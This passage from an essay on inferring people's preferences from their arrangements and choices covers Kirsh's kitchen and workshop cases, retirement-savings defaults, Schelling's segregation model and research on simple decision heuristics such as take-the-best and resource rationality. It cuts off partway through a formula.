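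Kirsh's other cases work similarly. Short-order cooks leave a knife beside the ingredient they will need next, to mark their place in the plan. Someone puts a roll of film by the front door so they don't leave without it. Supermarket baggers build up small piles of heavy, fragile or upright goods beside the till, and the largest pile reminds them what to pack soon. Dieters keep some foods in the pantry instead of the fridge to stop themselves from snacking. An observer may get the dieters' preference backwards by taking the inconvenient place as a sign that they don't much like the food.

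Not all of these people are following a rule of thumb like Alice's nearest-cupboard rule, and Kirsh regards most of them as experts. But he also adopts the view that experts plan little once a task is under way and rely on skills and rules that the scene in front of them triggers. The arrangement makes those rules usable. For example, a cook can follow the rule "use more of whichever row is longest" only after making rows. In such cases the arrangement serves mainly to help the person apply the next rule, and an observer who treats it as finished work will misread it even if the person is behaving sensibly.

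By-products also stay around because they might be useful. Carpenters only partly tidy up during a job, pushing small pieces of wood into a corner. The reason they most often gave Kirsh was that "they come in handy", for instance to protect a surface from a clamp. A robot that inferred that carpenters like scraps might keep them after the last job was finished, while one that inferred that carpenters don't care about them might throw them out halfway through a job.

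It is harder to say what the arrangement of a desk is for. Kirsh reports that Thomas Malone gave anecdotal evidence in 1983 that people are surprisingly good at finding documents in their own offices. This suggested that messy desks have hidden advantages, since a mess can in principle hold more categories and cross-references than a filing system. But in a later study by Mark Lansdale, which Kirsh also describes, people remembered the locations of computer icons poorly and complained that the locations were arbitrary. They did much better when they could use a system that made sense for the objects.

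A noisy-optimal observer of a messy desk would conclude either that its owner likes piles or that she does not mind them. Malone's evidence suggests that she may need them to find things. If so, a robot that tidied the desk would do damage even though she has no fondness for mess. Lansdale's results suggest that some piles may help nobody. Asking the owner to find a particular letter might show whether her piles help her, which a photograph of the desk cannot do.

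All this evidence is qualitative. Kirsh writes that, in general, we cannot meaningfully estimate how much mental work these arrangements save, and he did not count how often people arrange things this way. His examples show that the error can occur in ordinary kitchens and workshops, but not what share of a household's arrangements would cause it.

### Savers who split their money evenly

There is much better data on retirement accounts. In an American 401(k) plan, an employer offers a menu of investment funds and each employee decides how to divide her savings among them. The division on a given day is a state, like the contents of a cupboard. Economists would normally infer from it how much risk she is willing to take, because shares have higher average returns than bonds but vary more.

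The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler argued in 2001 that many employees follow a simple rule of spreading their money evenly over the funds on offer. Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix* summarises their data on 170 plans with assets of about $50 billion. They sorted the plans into three equal groups by the proportion of stock funds on the menu. Where stock funds made up 37% of the options on average, employees held 49% of their money in stocks. Where the proportion was 65%, they held 60%, and where it was 81%, they held 64%. Benartzi and Thaler calculated that a rational investor would raise her stock holdings only from 50% to 53% if the proportion of stock funds rose from 33% to 87%.

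A noisy-optimal observer who looked only at the holdings would conclude that employees in the third group are more willing to take risks than those in the first. The observer would conclude the opposite after applying the softmax rule to every dollar and treating each fund as a separate option. Placing dollars at random across the funds would put 37% of the money in stocks in the first group and 81% in the third. Compared with that, the first group leans towards stock funds, by odds of about 1.6 to 1 for each fund, and the third group leans away from them by about 2.4 to 1. The observer's conclusion about who likes risk therefore depends on how the observer describes the options, and neither conclusion is right if people are spreading money over the menu by a rule.

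Employers might choose menus to suit their staff, in which case real differences in taste would produce the same figures. Benartzi and Thaler therefore looked at one medium-sized company that changed its menu twice in four and a half years. The share invested in stocks rose when the company added stock funds and again when it dropped a bond fund. This counts against the idea that menus simply reflect employees' tastes, although the evidence comes from a single firm.

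*Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006), a larger study, reached a different result. It used the individual records of more than 570,000 savers in about 640 plans, whereas Benartzi and Thaler had relied mainly on experiments and plan-level totals. The plans offered between 4 and 59 funds, but the median saver used three or four regardless of how many were offered, and fewer than 0.5% of savers had money in every fund. In plans with more than ten funds, the proportion of stock funds offered had no correlation with the proportion of money that people put into stocks. In plans with fewer funds there was a correlation, but it explained little of the variation and could have arisen because a short list of funds limits people's choices.

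Huberman and Jiang did find a different even-split rule. Among 20,268 people who joined their plans in 2001 and used between two and five funds, about a third divided their contributions roughly evenly among the funds they had *chosen*. A noisy-optimal observer would have to suppose that equal shares exactly suit the risk attitudes of a third of these savers, but a rule is the more natural explanation. Huberman and Jiang note, however, that an even split need not be irrational, and a saver can still control how much risk she takes by choosing which funds to split her money between.

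Individual records are better suited to the question than plan totals, so the menu effect looks like a weak general explanation of how much risk American savers take. It may be stronger on unusual menus, but few savers in the larger study had one. For 95% of them, stock funds made up between 50% and 78% of the menu, compared with 37% in Benartzi and Thaler's first group. Together, the two studies suggest that an observer can learn something about a saver's appetite for risk from the funds she picked, but should put much less weight on the exact percentages she put in each.

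### Three percent in the money market

A default misleads an observer more, because the person may have done nothing. The organ donor registers described earlier come from two countries that differ in many ways besides their defaults. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compares employees of one large American company before and after it changed the default in its retirement plan. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to save. From then on, unless they declined, the company enrolled them and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a very cautious investment. They could change the percentage or the fund at any time.

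Madrian and Shea compared employees who joined in the year before the change with those who joined in the year after it, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37% were saving in the plan, compared with 86% in the later group. The later group put 80% of their contributions into the money market fund and 16% into stocks, while employees who had joined under the old system put less than 10% into the money market fund and roughly 70% into stocks. In the later group, 61% contributed exactly 3% of their pay and put all of it into the money market fund, compared with only 1% of longer-serving employees.

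A noisy-optimal observer with β = 1 would infer from the rise from 1% to 61% that this package had become about five points more attractive relative to everything else on offer. The observer would conclude that the company had begun to hire people who want to save, but only a little, and who fear the stock market. In fact, the two years' recruits were broadly similar, and the terms that should matter to an investor, such as the range of funds and the employer's contribution, had not changed. The company had also shortened the waiting period for joining the plan, but in a separate comparison, this made hardly any difference.

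The default also changed what willing savers did. If it had only brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, about 53% of the later group should have been contributing 3%, but 65% were. So around 12% of the group were apparently contributing 3% when they would have chosen another rate if they had signed up themselves. Most people who signed up themselves chose 6% or more, so an observer who treated these employees' contribution rates as deliberate choices would underestimate how much they wanted to save.

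The reply about effort applies here too, since employees who want to change a retirement plan must first learn what a money market fund is, then make a phone call or fill in a form. Madrian and Shea consider the possibility that this complexity leads people to put off the decision. But if changing a plan takes a lot of effort, an observer can learn little from the accounts about what employees want, and needs another kind of evidence.

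*Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reviews such evidence. One employer at first required every new employee to state a savings rate by a deadline, with no default, and later switched to voluntary enrollment. In the third month of employment, participation was 28 percentage points higher when people had to decide. The voluntary system took two and a half years to reach the same level. In a survey at another large company, 68% of employees said they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did so. Both results suggest that many people who are not saving would like to be, whereas a noisy-optimal observer would infer the opposite from their accounts.

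Inertia is only part of the explanation. Madrian and Shea conclude that many employees also took the default as investment advice from the company. Someone who keeps the 3% because she thinks her employer has worked out a good rate has made a decision of sorts, but it reveals more about her trust in the employer than about her attitude to risk. An observer would need to know which explanation applied, because people who never got round to changing the default may be less content with it than people who trust it.

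The accounts become more informative over time. Beshears and colleagues report that, at several large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points in the sixth month of employment but by 31 to 34 points in the thirty-sixth. The gap narrows because people who have to enrol themselves gradually do so. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lasting effect on savings is smaller still. At four large employers, the first year's data suggested that automatic enrolment was equivalent to raising the contribution rate by 2.2 percentage points. The estimate fell to 1.8 with five years of data, to 1.5 once the researchers counted employer contributions that people forfeit by leaving early, and to 0.6 once they counted withdrawals when people changed jobs.

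Only the first of these reductions clearly comes from people acting on wishes that the default had hidden. Forfeited contributions depend on the plan's rules, and a withdrawal may reflect an urgent need for cash. Still, if someone has had an account for many years and has had several reasons to look at it, the account is better evidence of what she wants than one she acquired three months ago. RLSP would also treat the older account as better evidence, but only because it would wrongly count each month in which nobody touched the account as another decision in favour of the default.

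### Separate buildings that nobody asked for

In the cases so far, the observer misunderstands one person at a time. But many people acting together can produce a state that few or none of them want, so even an observer who correctly understands each person's rule can't safely infer that they wanted the result.

In *Models of Segregation* (1969), the economist Thomas Schelling simulated residential segregation using two groups of people who move around an area according to their preferences about who their neighbours are. He varied the ratio of the groups and how many neighbours of their own kind people demanded, and asked how far an observer can infer individual preferences from segregation. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) presents a similar simulation and a mathematical model of an area divided into compartments.

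In an invented example, two buildings have ten flats each, with five green and five blue households in each building. Every household follows the same rule, which is to stay as long as at least four of the ten households in its building, including itself, share its colour. Everyone is content at first. Then two blue households from the first building exchange flats with two green ones from the second, for reasons unrelated to colour, such as a new job or a wish for a balcony. The first building now has seven green households and three blue ones, and the second has the reverse. The three households in each minority are below the threshold, so they change places, and each building is left with only one colour. No household moves back, because the first to do so would be the only one of its colour in the building.

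An observer who arrives at this point sees the colours completely separated, which would happen about once in 92,000 times if the flats were assigned at random. The observer is therefore right to conclude that the households are not indifferent to colour. But a noisy-optimal model in which each household independently picks a building by its own preferences can explain the pattern only by a strong wish to live among one's own colour, and it fits better the stronger it assumes that wish to be. In fact, every household would have been content in a building where its colour was in the minority. The threshold rule is not the only source of the problem, since households that carefully chose the best available flat, given where everyone else lived, could get stuck in the same way. The observer's more basic mistake is to treat an outcome that depends on everyone's moves as though each household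 had chosen it.

Schelling (1971) concluded that "inferences about individual motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns." A model of how people respond to each other can still exclude some motives. In the two buildings, it excludes complete indifference, and if moving were easy, it would also exclude a strong preference for mixed company.

The model has serious critics as an account of how real cities became segregated. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a fellow blogger's objection that people actively enforced and collectively sustained neighbourhood segregation, so it was not just an unpleasant by-product of innocuous choices. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a researcher's annotated reading list, praises the model for showing that individual actions can lead to outcomes nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation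 arose in America.

Enforcement makes preferences even harder to infer. If landlords and neighbours kept a family out of most of a city, an observer can learn very little from its address about where it wanted to live. Someone using a noisy-optimal model that treats every street as an option would attribute the separation to the family's taste, just as a robot that does not know about a locked cupboard misreads glasses on a draining board. Mild preferences, strong preferences and exclusion by force can all produce the same housing pattern, but they call for very different responses from anyone who wants to give the residents what they want.

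Researchers have therefore looked for evidence beyond the map. *Neighborhoods and Individual Preferences* (2024) describes 2006 work in which Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare replaced Schelling's threshold with other assumptions about how people judge a neighbourhood. They combined their model with survey data to find which assumptions about individual preferences were most plausible.

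## When do people use simple rules, and when do the rules work?

To improve on the noisy-optimal model, an observer needs to know which rules people follow. Psychologists have described several rules precisely enough to program. They use simulations to measure how accurate a rule is, and experiments to test whether people use it. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because people may ignore an accurate rule or keep following a poor one.

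### Four rules, step by step

The house buyer who took the first house within her price and size limits was *satisficing*, Simon's word for settling on a good-enough option. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets the level. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that the level can stay fixed or change with experience, so a buyer who has seen twenty unsuitable houses may start to accept smaller ones. The result depends on the order in which options appear, so two buyers with the same tastes can end up in very different houses.

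The *equal split* gives each of N options a 1/N share of the total. Many retirement savers divide their money this way among the funds they have picked. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) points out that certain utility functions can also explain a habit of choosing the middle option, so the choices alone may not show that a rule produced them.

The other two rules compare options on *cues*, pieces of information that point towards an answer. A cue's *validity* is the proportion of correct answers it gives when the options differ on it. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced *take-the-best*, which goes through the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and chooses by that cue alone. *Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with the higher count. If no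 cue separates the options, or the counts are equal, the person guesses. Researchers usually compare both rules with the *weighted-additive* rule, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose Alice has a new serving dish and wants to put it where she will find it quickly. She is choosing between a cupboard and a drawer.

| Cue | Validity | Cupboard | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
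| Holds similar things | 0.90 | yes | no |
| Close to the table | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Easy to reach | 0.65 | no | yes |
| Has room to spare | 0.60 | yes | yes |

Take-the-best stops at the first row and picks the cupboard. If both places had held similar things, it would have gone on to the second row and picked the drawer. Tallying picks the drawer by three cues to two. The weighted-additive rule, which weights each cue by its validity, also picks the drawer, by 1.95 to 1.50.

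However, the weighted sum isn't automatically right. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the cues are independent given the correct answer, the best weight for a cue with validity v is ln(v / (1 − v)). The three cues on which the places differ then have weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.62. The cupboard scores 2.20 and the drawer 1.47, so take-the-best was right. But if the first cue had a validity of only 0.75, its weight would fall to 1.10, the drawer would score higher and tallying would be right.

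People also make mistakes when they follow rules. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) allows for this by putting the two tallies through the same softmax formula that the noisy-optimal model applies to rewards. Alice would then usually, but not always, choose the drawer.

### Why ignoring information can help

A rule that ignores cues can predict better than one that uses them all, because it has less to learn from experience. Statisticians divide a method's expected error on new cases into three parts:

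expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is a consistent error in predictions, and variance is how much predictions differ when they are learned from different samples of experience. Noise is what no method could predict. If Alice estimates a separate weight for every cue from a few searches for lost dishes, each weight will partly reflect accidents, such as a day when somebody else had moved the dish. Tallying gives every cue the same weight, which is probably wrong but doesn't change with the accidents in her experience.

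A close fit to past cases can be misleading. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) fitted curves to a year of temperatures. A fourth-degree polynomial, which is a fairly simple curve, missed by 5.1°F on average, and a 25th-degree polynomial missed by 4.3°F. But a curve with that many bends can fit chance variations in one year's weather that will not recur. A fair comparison of methods therefore has to test them on cases not used to fit them.

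Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, calculated how quickly people could learn the parts of a simple rule. Suppose a cue points the right way 70% of the time, but Alice does not know which way that is. After one informative example she guesses the direction correctly with probability 0.7, and her next decision is correct with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

After one example, her accuracy is already 83% of the best she could ever achieve with that cue, and no cue gives a lower percentage. When the order of two cues matters, she also learns quickly which to consult first. If the cues are right 90% and 70% of the time, one example gives her the correct order with probability 0.6, and she then decides correctly 82% of the time, compared with a maximum of 90%.

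### Which settings suit which rule

When one cue matters much more than the others, take-the-best loses nothing by stopping early. For example, if yes-or-no cues have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the later cues together cannot outweigh an earlier one. Researchers call such weights *noncompensatory*, and call weights *compensatory* if weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one. Tallying does better when the cues are about equally valid. Both rules improve relative to regression when there are few examples compared with the number of cues.

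The choice of rule matters less when the cues agree. If every cue that separates two options favours the same one, take-the-best, tallying and any weighted sum with the right signs will all choose it. A weaker kind of agreement, *cumulative dominance*, is enough for take-the-best to match the weighted sum. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear decision rule as aspiration for simple decision heuristics*, illustrates it with two piles of coins. The first has six one-dollar, four fifty-cent and two ten-cent coins, and the second has three, five and one. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but if we keep a running count from the most valuable coins down, the first is always ahead, by 6 to 3, then 10 to 8, then 12 to 9. We can therefore tell that the first pile is worth more without adding up the money.

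Şimşek looked for these structures in 51 real data sets from fields such as biology, sport and economics. On average, cumulative dominance settled 58% of the comparisons, or 87% when numerical cues were reduced to high or low. Strictly noncompensatory weights were rare, but in the median data set with high-or-low cues, the first cue that separated two options gave the same answer as the full weighted sum in 96% of comparisons. In the median data set, choosing by that cue alone was as accurate as the weighted sum with high-or-low cues, and 96% as accurate with the original numbers. However, the one-cue rule took its order of cues from the fitted weighted sum, so although a good one-cue rule usually exists, a person would still have to find it.

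### How the rules compare with regression

In the best-known contest, in 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested simple rules against multiple regression in 20 environments. The methods had to predict such things as school dropout rates and the fertility of fish, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*. Binz and colleagues report that the simple rule take-the-best and regression did equally well on average. Take-the-best did better in later studies that scored methods only on unseen cases, and Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, count this finding among the main achievements of research on ecological rationality.

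The larger test by Şimşek and Buckmann is less favourable to simple rules. They trained each method on half of the objects in each of 63 data sets, then had it compare pairs from the other half.

| Method | What it has to learn | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | a weight for every cue | 74.7% |
| Decision tree | a branching series of questions | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | the direction and order of the cues | 74.3% |
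| Single best cue | one cue and its direction | 73.4% |
| Tallying | the direction of each cue | 72.5% |

The methods' accuracies differ by at most 2.2 percentage points, with regression slightly ahead. But when the methods had seen very few comparisons, tallying was generally the most accurate. *Simple Regression Models* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2017) found a similar advantage when the task was to predict a quantity. Across 60 data sets, equal weights routinely beat state-of-the-art regression methods. Simple rules are thus only slightly less accurate in most settings, and more accurate in some where experience is scarce, as it probably often is for someone who has just moved into a new kitchen.

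Critics object that take-the-best is simple only once somebody has worked out the order of the cues. One group calculated that this would require 30,627 comparisons for a standard task about the populations of German cities. Şimşek and Buckmann reply that learners make most of their progress from a few independent examples. People can also learn from others whether a cue indicates a higher or lower value, or work it out from what they know about causes.

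### What people do when information costs something

Some experts report using such rules. When a passenger plane lost both engines over New York in January 2009, the crew had to judge whether it could glide back to the airport. The copilot, Jeffrey Skiles, later explained that pilots watch whether their destination stays still in the windshield. If it rises, the plane will fall short. We cannot tell from such reports how common rules are, so psychologists give many people the same choices and check which rule best predicts each person's answers.

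In a 2003 experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, 24 people repeatedly chose between two company shares. For each choice, they could buy up to six cues at a penny each, and they earned seven pence if they chose correctly. Buying all six left at most a penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average, so people had a strong reason to buy few cues. Even so, Newell and colleagues concluded that only 11 people used take-the-best by the end. Another nine weighed several cues, and four seemed to choose at random.

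Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, adds that the order in which people bought cues does not show which rule they used. Someone who adds up weighted evidence would also start with the most valid cue, and could stop once the remaining cues could no longer change the answer. Where people stopped is more informative. A third always stopped at the first cue that separated the shares, and the others did so in 70% of their choices.

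Demands on memory have a similar effect to money. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer had people recall the cues instead of reading them. They classified 72% as users of take-the-best when another task was taxing the participants' memory, and 56% when it was not. In other experiments that Binz and colleagues review, older people and people under emotional stress also tended to use simpler strategies.

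### How people learn which rule to use

People do not always begin with the rule that suits a setting. *Strategy selection learning*, a theory that Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed, treats the choice of rule as a habit that success strengthens. Each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), and a person uses it with probability

P(i) = q(i) / Σ q(j)

where the sum covers all the strategies she knows. After she uses a strategy, its payoff is added to its expectancy. The theory also includes a chance of error in applying the strategy.

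Rieskamp fitted this theory to the share-picking experiment. Despite the high price of information, the average person started with a 0.59 probability of weighing up the cues and a 0.41 probability of using take-the-best. The estimated strength of these starting preferences was equivalent to 18 correct answers, or 126 pence, with about 74 pence for weighing up the cues and 52 for take-the-best. Before subtracting the cost of cues, four successes with take-the-best at seven pence each would have been enough to close the gap.

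But people are slow to give up a rule that has worked for a long time. In 2006, Bröder and Schiffer had people make 80 choices among shares in a setting that favoured either take-the-best or weighing up the cues (the weighted-additive rule). For half of the participants, they then changed the setting for another 80 choices. In Rieskamp's reanalysis, 79% of people used take-the-best in the first phase when it was the better strategy, and 58% used the weighted-additive rule when that was better. After the change, 65% of those who now needed take-the-best used it, but only 27% of those who now needed the weighted-additive rule did.

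The theory explains why so few of the latter group switched. Someone who nearly always uses one strategy seldom tries another, so they seldom discover that the other now works better. For the same reason, Alice might keep putting mugs in the old cupboard after the dishwasher has moved. The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern, because Rieskamp considered only two strategies. Bröder and Schiffer's original analysis included more ways of weighing cues and found no switch towards take-the-best. People also adapted somewhat faster than the theory predicted.

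### When all the information is in view

Most of the evidence for take-the-best comes from experiments in which people had to pay for cues, uncover them one at a time or remember them. In the 1980s, John Payne and colleagues found that people under time pressure turned to simpler strategies, but their participants had to uncover hidden values on a screen. In 2008, Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch argued that people used simpler strategies because the values were hidden. When they displayed all the values at once, most people combined the cues in about a second and a half.

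*Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) compared how well weighted averaging and take-the-best predicted the choices of 54 people, who chose between job candidates under time limits of three to five seconds. The candidates had scores from 1 to 9 on three, four or five qualities, and the experimenters stated how much each quality should count. Weighted averaging predicted choices better than take-the-best for 69% of people with three or four qualities and 63% with five. In a second experiment with 63 people, the shares were only 51% with three qualities and 40% with four. Time pressure alone does not force people to use one cue, but many still do.

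These choices could also come from people who decide on a single quality, picked at random each time but more often an important one, since over many choices they would appear to weight all the qualities. Atun and colleagues used response times to separate the two explanations. When one candidate is far better on some qualities and far worse on others, a person who looks at one quality will usually see a large difference and decide quickly. A person who averages the qualities won't decide faster, because the differences cancel out. Among people whose choices fitted both explanations, large opposing differences did not speed up decisions, which favours averaging.

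The first experiment also raised a problem for take-the-best. People who seemed to use it were slower and less confident when the other qualities favoured the candidate they rejected, even after accounting for how much the candidates differed on the main quality. They had evidently noticed those other qualities, even though their choices did not reflect them.

Yet this setting was unusually favourable to weighing the cues, since the experimenters supplied the weights and told people after each choice whether it was correct. Binz and colleagues found that people's strategies depended heavily on what they knew about the cues. When people knew which cue was most important, most used that cue alone, and when they knew only which way each cue pointed, most weighted the cues equally, even though all the information was free. Without either hint, they combined the cues, giving them different weights.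 A model of how limited minds might best learn such tasks had predicted this pattern. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reanalysed human choices made without hints and likewise found that a model adapted to the statistics of the problems usually explained the choices better than a single-cue or equal-weights rule did.

### Choices about what people want

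The questions in these experiments had a right answer, such as the more profitable share. Preference learning is about choices where the answer depends on what the person wants, and there is much less evidence about rules in such cases. The largest recent study is *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026). About 3,760 American adults chose between pairs of immigrants to admit, election candidates and climate policies, with 30 choices of each kind and no instructions on how to decide.

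In the first experiment, take-the-best was the most common classification. It fit 54% of people when the two options differed on every attribute and 45% when they shared some. The weighted-additive rule was next, at 30% and 40%. Between two thirds and three quarters of people changed strategy from one topic to another, so an observer who knows which rule someone uses to choose candidates should not assume that the person uses the same rule for climate policy.

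The percentages show which strategy best matches people's choices, which may not be the strategy they used. If one attribute's weight exceeds all the others combined, a weighted sum makes the same choices as take-the-best, and Banavar and Bansak's method labels it as take-the-best. Banavar and Bansak therefore also examined response times. People in the take-the-best group answered faster than those in the weighted-additive group, and shared attributes slowed only the take-the-best group, as expected if they had to move on to the next attribute. Atun and colleagues found no such difference in overall speed between their groups, so the evidence from response times is inconsistent so far.

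### One flexible model or several rules

Some critics argue that separate rules are unnecessary. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (2026) uses a network that processes all the cues together, with a sensitivity parameter P for each person. A higher P gives strong cues more weight relative to weak ones. In a simplified version, Alice could raise each validity to the power P before adding them. Leaving out the cue that both places share, the drawer scores 1.35 and the cupboard 0.90 when P = 1. When P = 3, the cupboard scores higher, 0.73 to 0.62, and Alice appears to be using take-the-best. Another proposal is that people gather evidence one cue at a time until they have enough, and that those who need very little stop after the first cue.

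These models have some support even in data that seemed to favour rules. A reanalysis of Rieskamp and Otto's experiment found that a mixture of take-the-best and weighing up described people better in the setting designed for take-the-best. But in 2007 Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky found response times that fitted a one-cue process, even though all the cues were visible. Atun and colleagues suggest the results differ because Bergert and Nosofsky's participants had to learn the cues' importance from examples. The best cue and the weighted sum always agreed in those examples, so participants had no reason to learn more than one cue.

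A flexible model can also fit a rule-follower's choices without explaining them. If P has to change whenever the setting does, the model must also explain why P changes, which strategy selection learning tries to do. The disagreement matters for inferring preferences because the same choice of cupboard could mean that Alice cares little about how easy the dish is to reach, or that she chose before considering it.

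### Four tests for a human model

This evidence suggests four tests for any human model that an inference method might use.

The model should predict individual people's choices in the familiar setting, including choices that weren't used to fit it, because averages can hide that some people weigh several cues while others use only one. But passing this test is not enough, since take-the-best and a weighted sum with very unequal weights can make identical predictions.

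A model should predict what changes in a new setting. When Bröder and Schiffer changed the task, only some people switched strategy, whereas a model of perfect adaptation would have predicted that everyone would switch, and a model of fixed rules that nobody would. If the dishwasher in Alice's kitchen is moved, a model should predict whether the mugs will be moved near it, and how long that will take.

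Take-the-best always needs an order of cues, but that order doesn't always express a person's goal. For the people picking shares, it was a belief about which cues predicted profit, while their goal was to earn money. For the people choosing immigrants, it may express what they care about most. Even there, an attribute that plays no part in a choice may still matter to the person. Banavar and Bansak's model often gave an attribute either a very high weight or almost none, but people's own ratings of how much weight they had given each attribute weren't so sharply divided. Banavar and Bansak attribute this to people's limited ability to describe their own decisions. It could also mean that people care about things they never get to when following their rule.

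Simple rules are harder to model for a robot in a kitchen, which sees only the result, than for the experimenters, who recorded every choice and all the options. To calculate how a satisficer would have filled the cupboards, the robot needs to know or guess the order in which she looked at them. Strategy selection learning is even harder to use. RLSP can add up all possible pasts efficiently because Alice's next action depends only on the current state, the time left and her reward function. If her next action also depends on how well each of her strategies has worked so far, the algorithm has to keep separate totals for every combination of room state and past success, and even a small grid world could become too large to compute.

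## Can a heuristic be modelled as the best use of limited thinking?

A list of rules does not tell an observer which one Alice will follow in a new kitchen. *Resource rationality* offers a way to work this out. It is the view that people make the best use of limited thinking, trading the quality of a decision against the cost of reaching it. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the approach in 2020. Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, put it into a formula which, without the parts specific to games, reads

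h* = argmax E[reward(h) − cost(h)]

Here h is a heuristic and cost(h) is the mental effort of using it, in the same units as reward. E averages over all the problems a person meets in a setting, and h* is the heuristic that leaves her best off.

Suppose that putting each dish in the nearest cupboard with room earns Alice six points on average, minus one point for the effort of thinking. Weighing up every cue earns eight points, minus four for thinking. The simple rule leaves her with five points and weighing every cue leaves her with four, so she should follow the rule. If the dishes mattered twice as much to her, the rule would leave her with 11 points and weighing every cue would leave her with 12, so she should weigh the cues. Higher stakes can therefore change how she decides and what kind of mistake she makes, whereas in the noisy-optimal model they only make mistakes rarer.

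Because the formula averages over a whole setting, it also predicts that people will stick to a good rule in the occasional case where it fails. Callaway and colleagues tested this with 600 people, who each played 50 different two-player games, once each. For half the people, outcomes that were good for one player tended to be good for the other. For the rest, one player's gain was usually the other's loss. In the first setting, an effective rule that takes little thought is to look for an outcome that suits both players. In the second, it is to pick the option with the highest guaranteed payoff.

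Four of the 50 games were the same for everybody. One was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate earn eight points each, but each does at least as well by defecting, whatever the other does. Of the people used to friendly games, 53% cooperated, compared with 34% of those used to hostile ones. A model in which people followed rules well adapted to the games they had been playing predicted their choices better than models in which they cared about others. An observer who saw only this game would instead conclude that the first group was more generous.

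### Rules that nobody put in

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) derives rules from the formula instead of picking them from a list. In the task, a person chooses one of six gambles, each of which pays a different amount under each of four possible outcomes. She knows how likely the outcomes are, but she has to click on a payoff to see it, and in most versions every click deducts points. The clicks let the researchers see which payoffs she considers, and the deductions stand in for the effort of thinking.

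Krueger and colleagues treated choosing how to decide as a problem of its own. At each step, the person has beliefs about what every gamble is worth. She can pay for another click, which makes those beliefs more precise, or stop and take the gamble that looks best. For 50 versions of the task, a reinforcement learning algorithm searched for the policy that would earn the most after paying for clicks. The versions differed in the price of a click, the size of the payoffs and how unequal the outcomes' probabilities were.

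The algorithm had no list of heuristics, but it arrived at take-the-best, which looks only at what each gamble pays under the most likely outcome. When clicks were free, it usually looked at nearly everything, as the weighted-additive rule requires. It also found two hybrids that psychologists had overlooked. One checks what each gamble pays under the most likely outcome, one gamble at a time, and stops at the first payoff that is good enough, as a satisficer would. The other goes on to check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

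When 2,368 people played the same versions, their behaviour fell into these four patterns and a fifth, choosing without looking at anything. They mostly changed strategy in the directions the model predicted. Take-the-best became more common as one outcome became much likelier than the rest, and the most frugal hybrid became more common as the price of a click rose.

People adapted less well than these trends suggest, earning only 57.1% of the model's points. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to people using the wrong strategy for the occasion, mostly guessing when it would have been better to look. They attribute another 23% to demands that the model leaves out, such as the effort of moving a mouse and taking in a number. But that figure assumes that people respond perfectly to those demands, and they may instead look at too little. According to the 2022 abstract, people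 tend to collect too little information, but the abstract of the published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), omits this.

Binz and colleagues, whose experiments with hints about the cues came up earlier, put the cost of thinking somewhere else, in how much the mind has to store. They trained a neural network on many choice problems to minimise

prediction error + k · description length

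where the description length is the number of bits it takes to store the network, and k sets how scarce storage is. With k at zero, the network often combined several cues. With a small penalty, it responded to each hint with the rule that most people had used, a single cue or equal weights. Familiarity with the problems was not enough to produce these rules, and the network needed a limit on storage as well.

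The network matches individual people unusually closely. It gave the best account of 23 of the 28 people who knew the cues' order of importance, all 24 who knew only which way each cue pointed, and 22 of the 27 who had neither hint. For this last group, Binz and colleagues had cut the task from four cues to two because many people could not cope with four. In all three experiments, people whose choices fitted a higher k also answered faster. Since Binz and colleagues estimated k from choices alone, this suggests that k measures something real about a person's thinking.

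The two derivations measure the effort of thinking differently, and the choice of measure affects which rules they produce. Binz and colleagues point out that theories built from single steps of thought easily produce one-cue rules but have trouble producing equal weighting.

### Planning in a simplified picture

These rules all concern a single choice, but filling a kitchen or crossing a room takes a plan. People can make planning easier by leaving out parts of the task. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call such a simplified picture of a task a *construal*. For example, someone who wants to move a coffee table may picture it sliding as she pulls it but leave out the couch behind her. She then backs into the couch because her plan didn't account for it.

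According to their theory, *value-guided construal*, people choose the picture c with the highest value of representation:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

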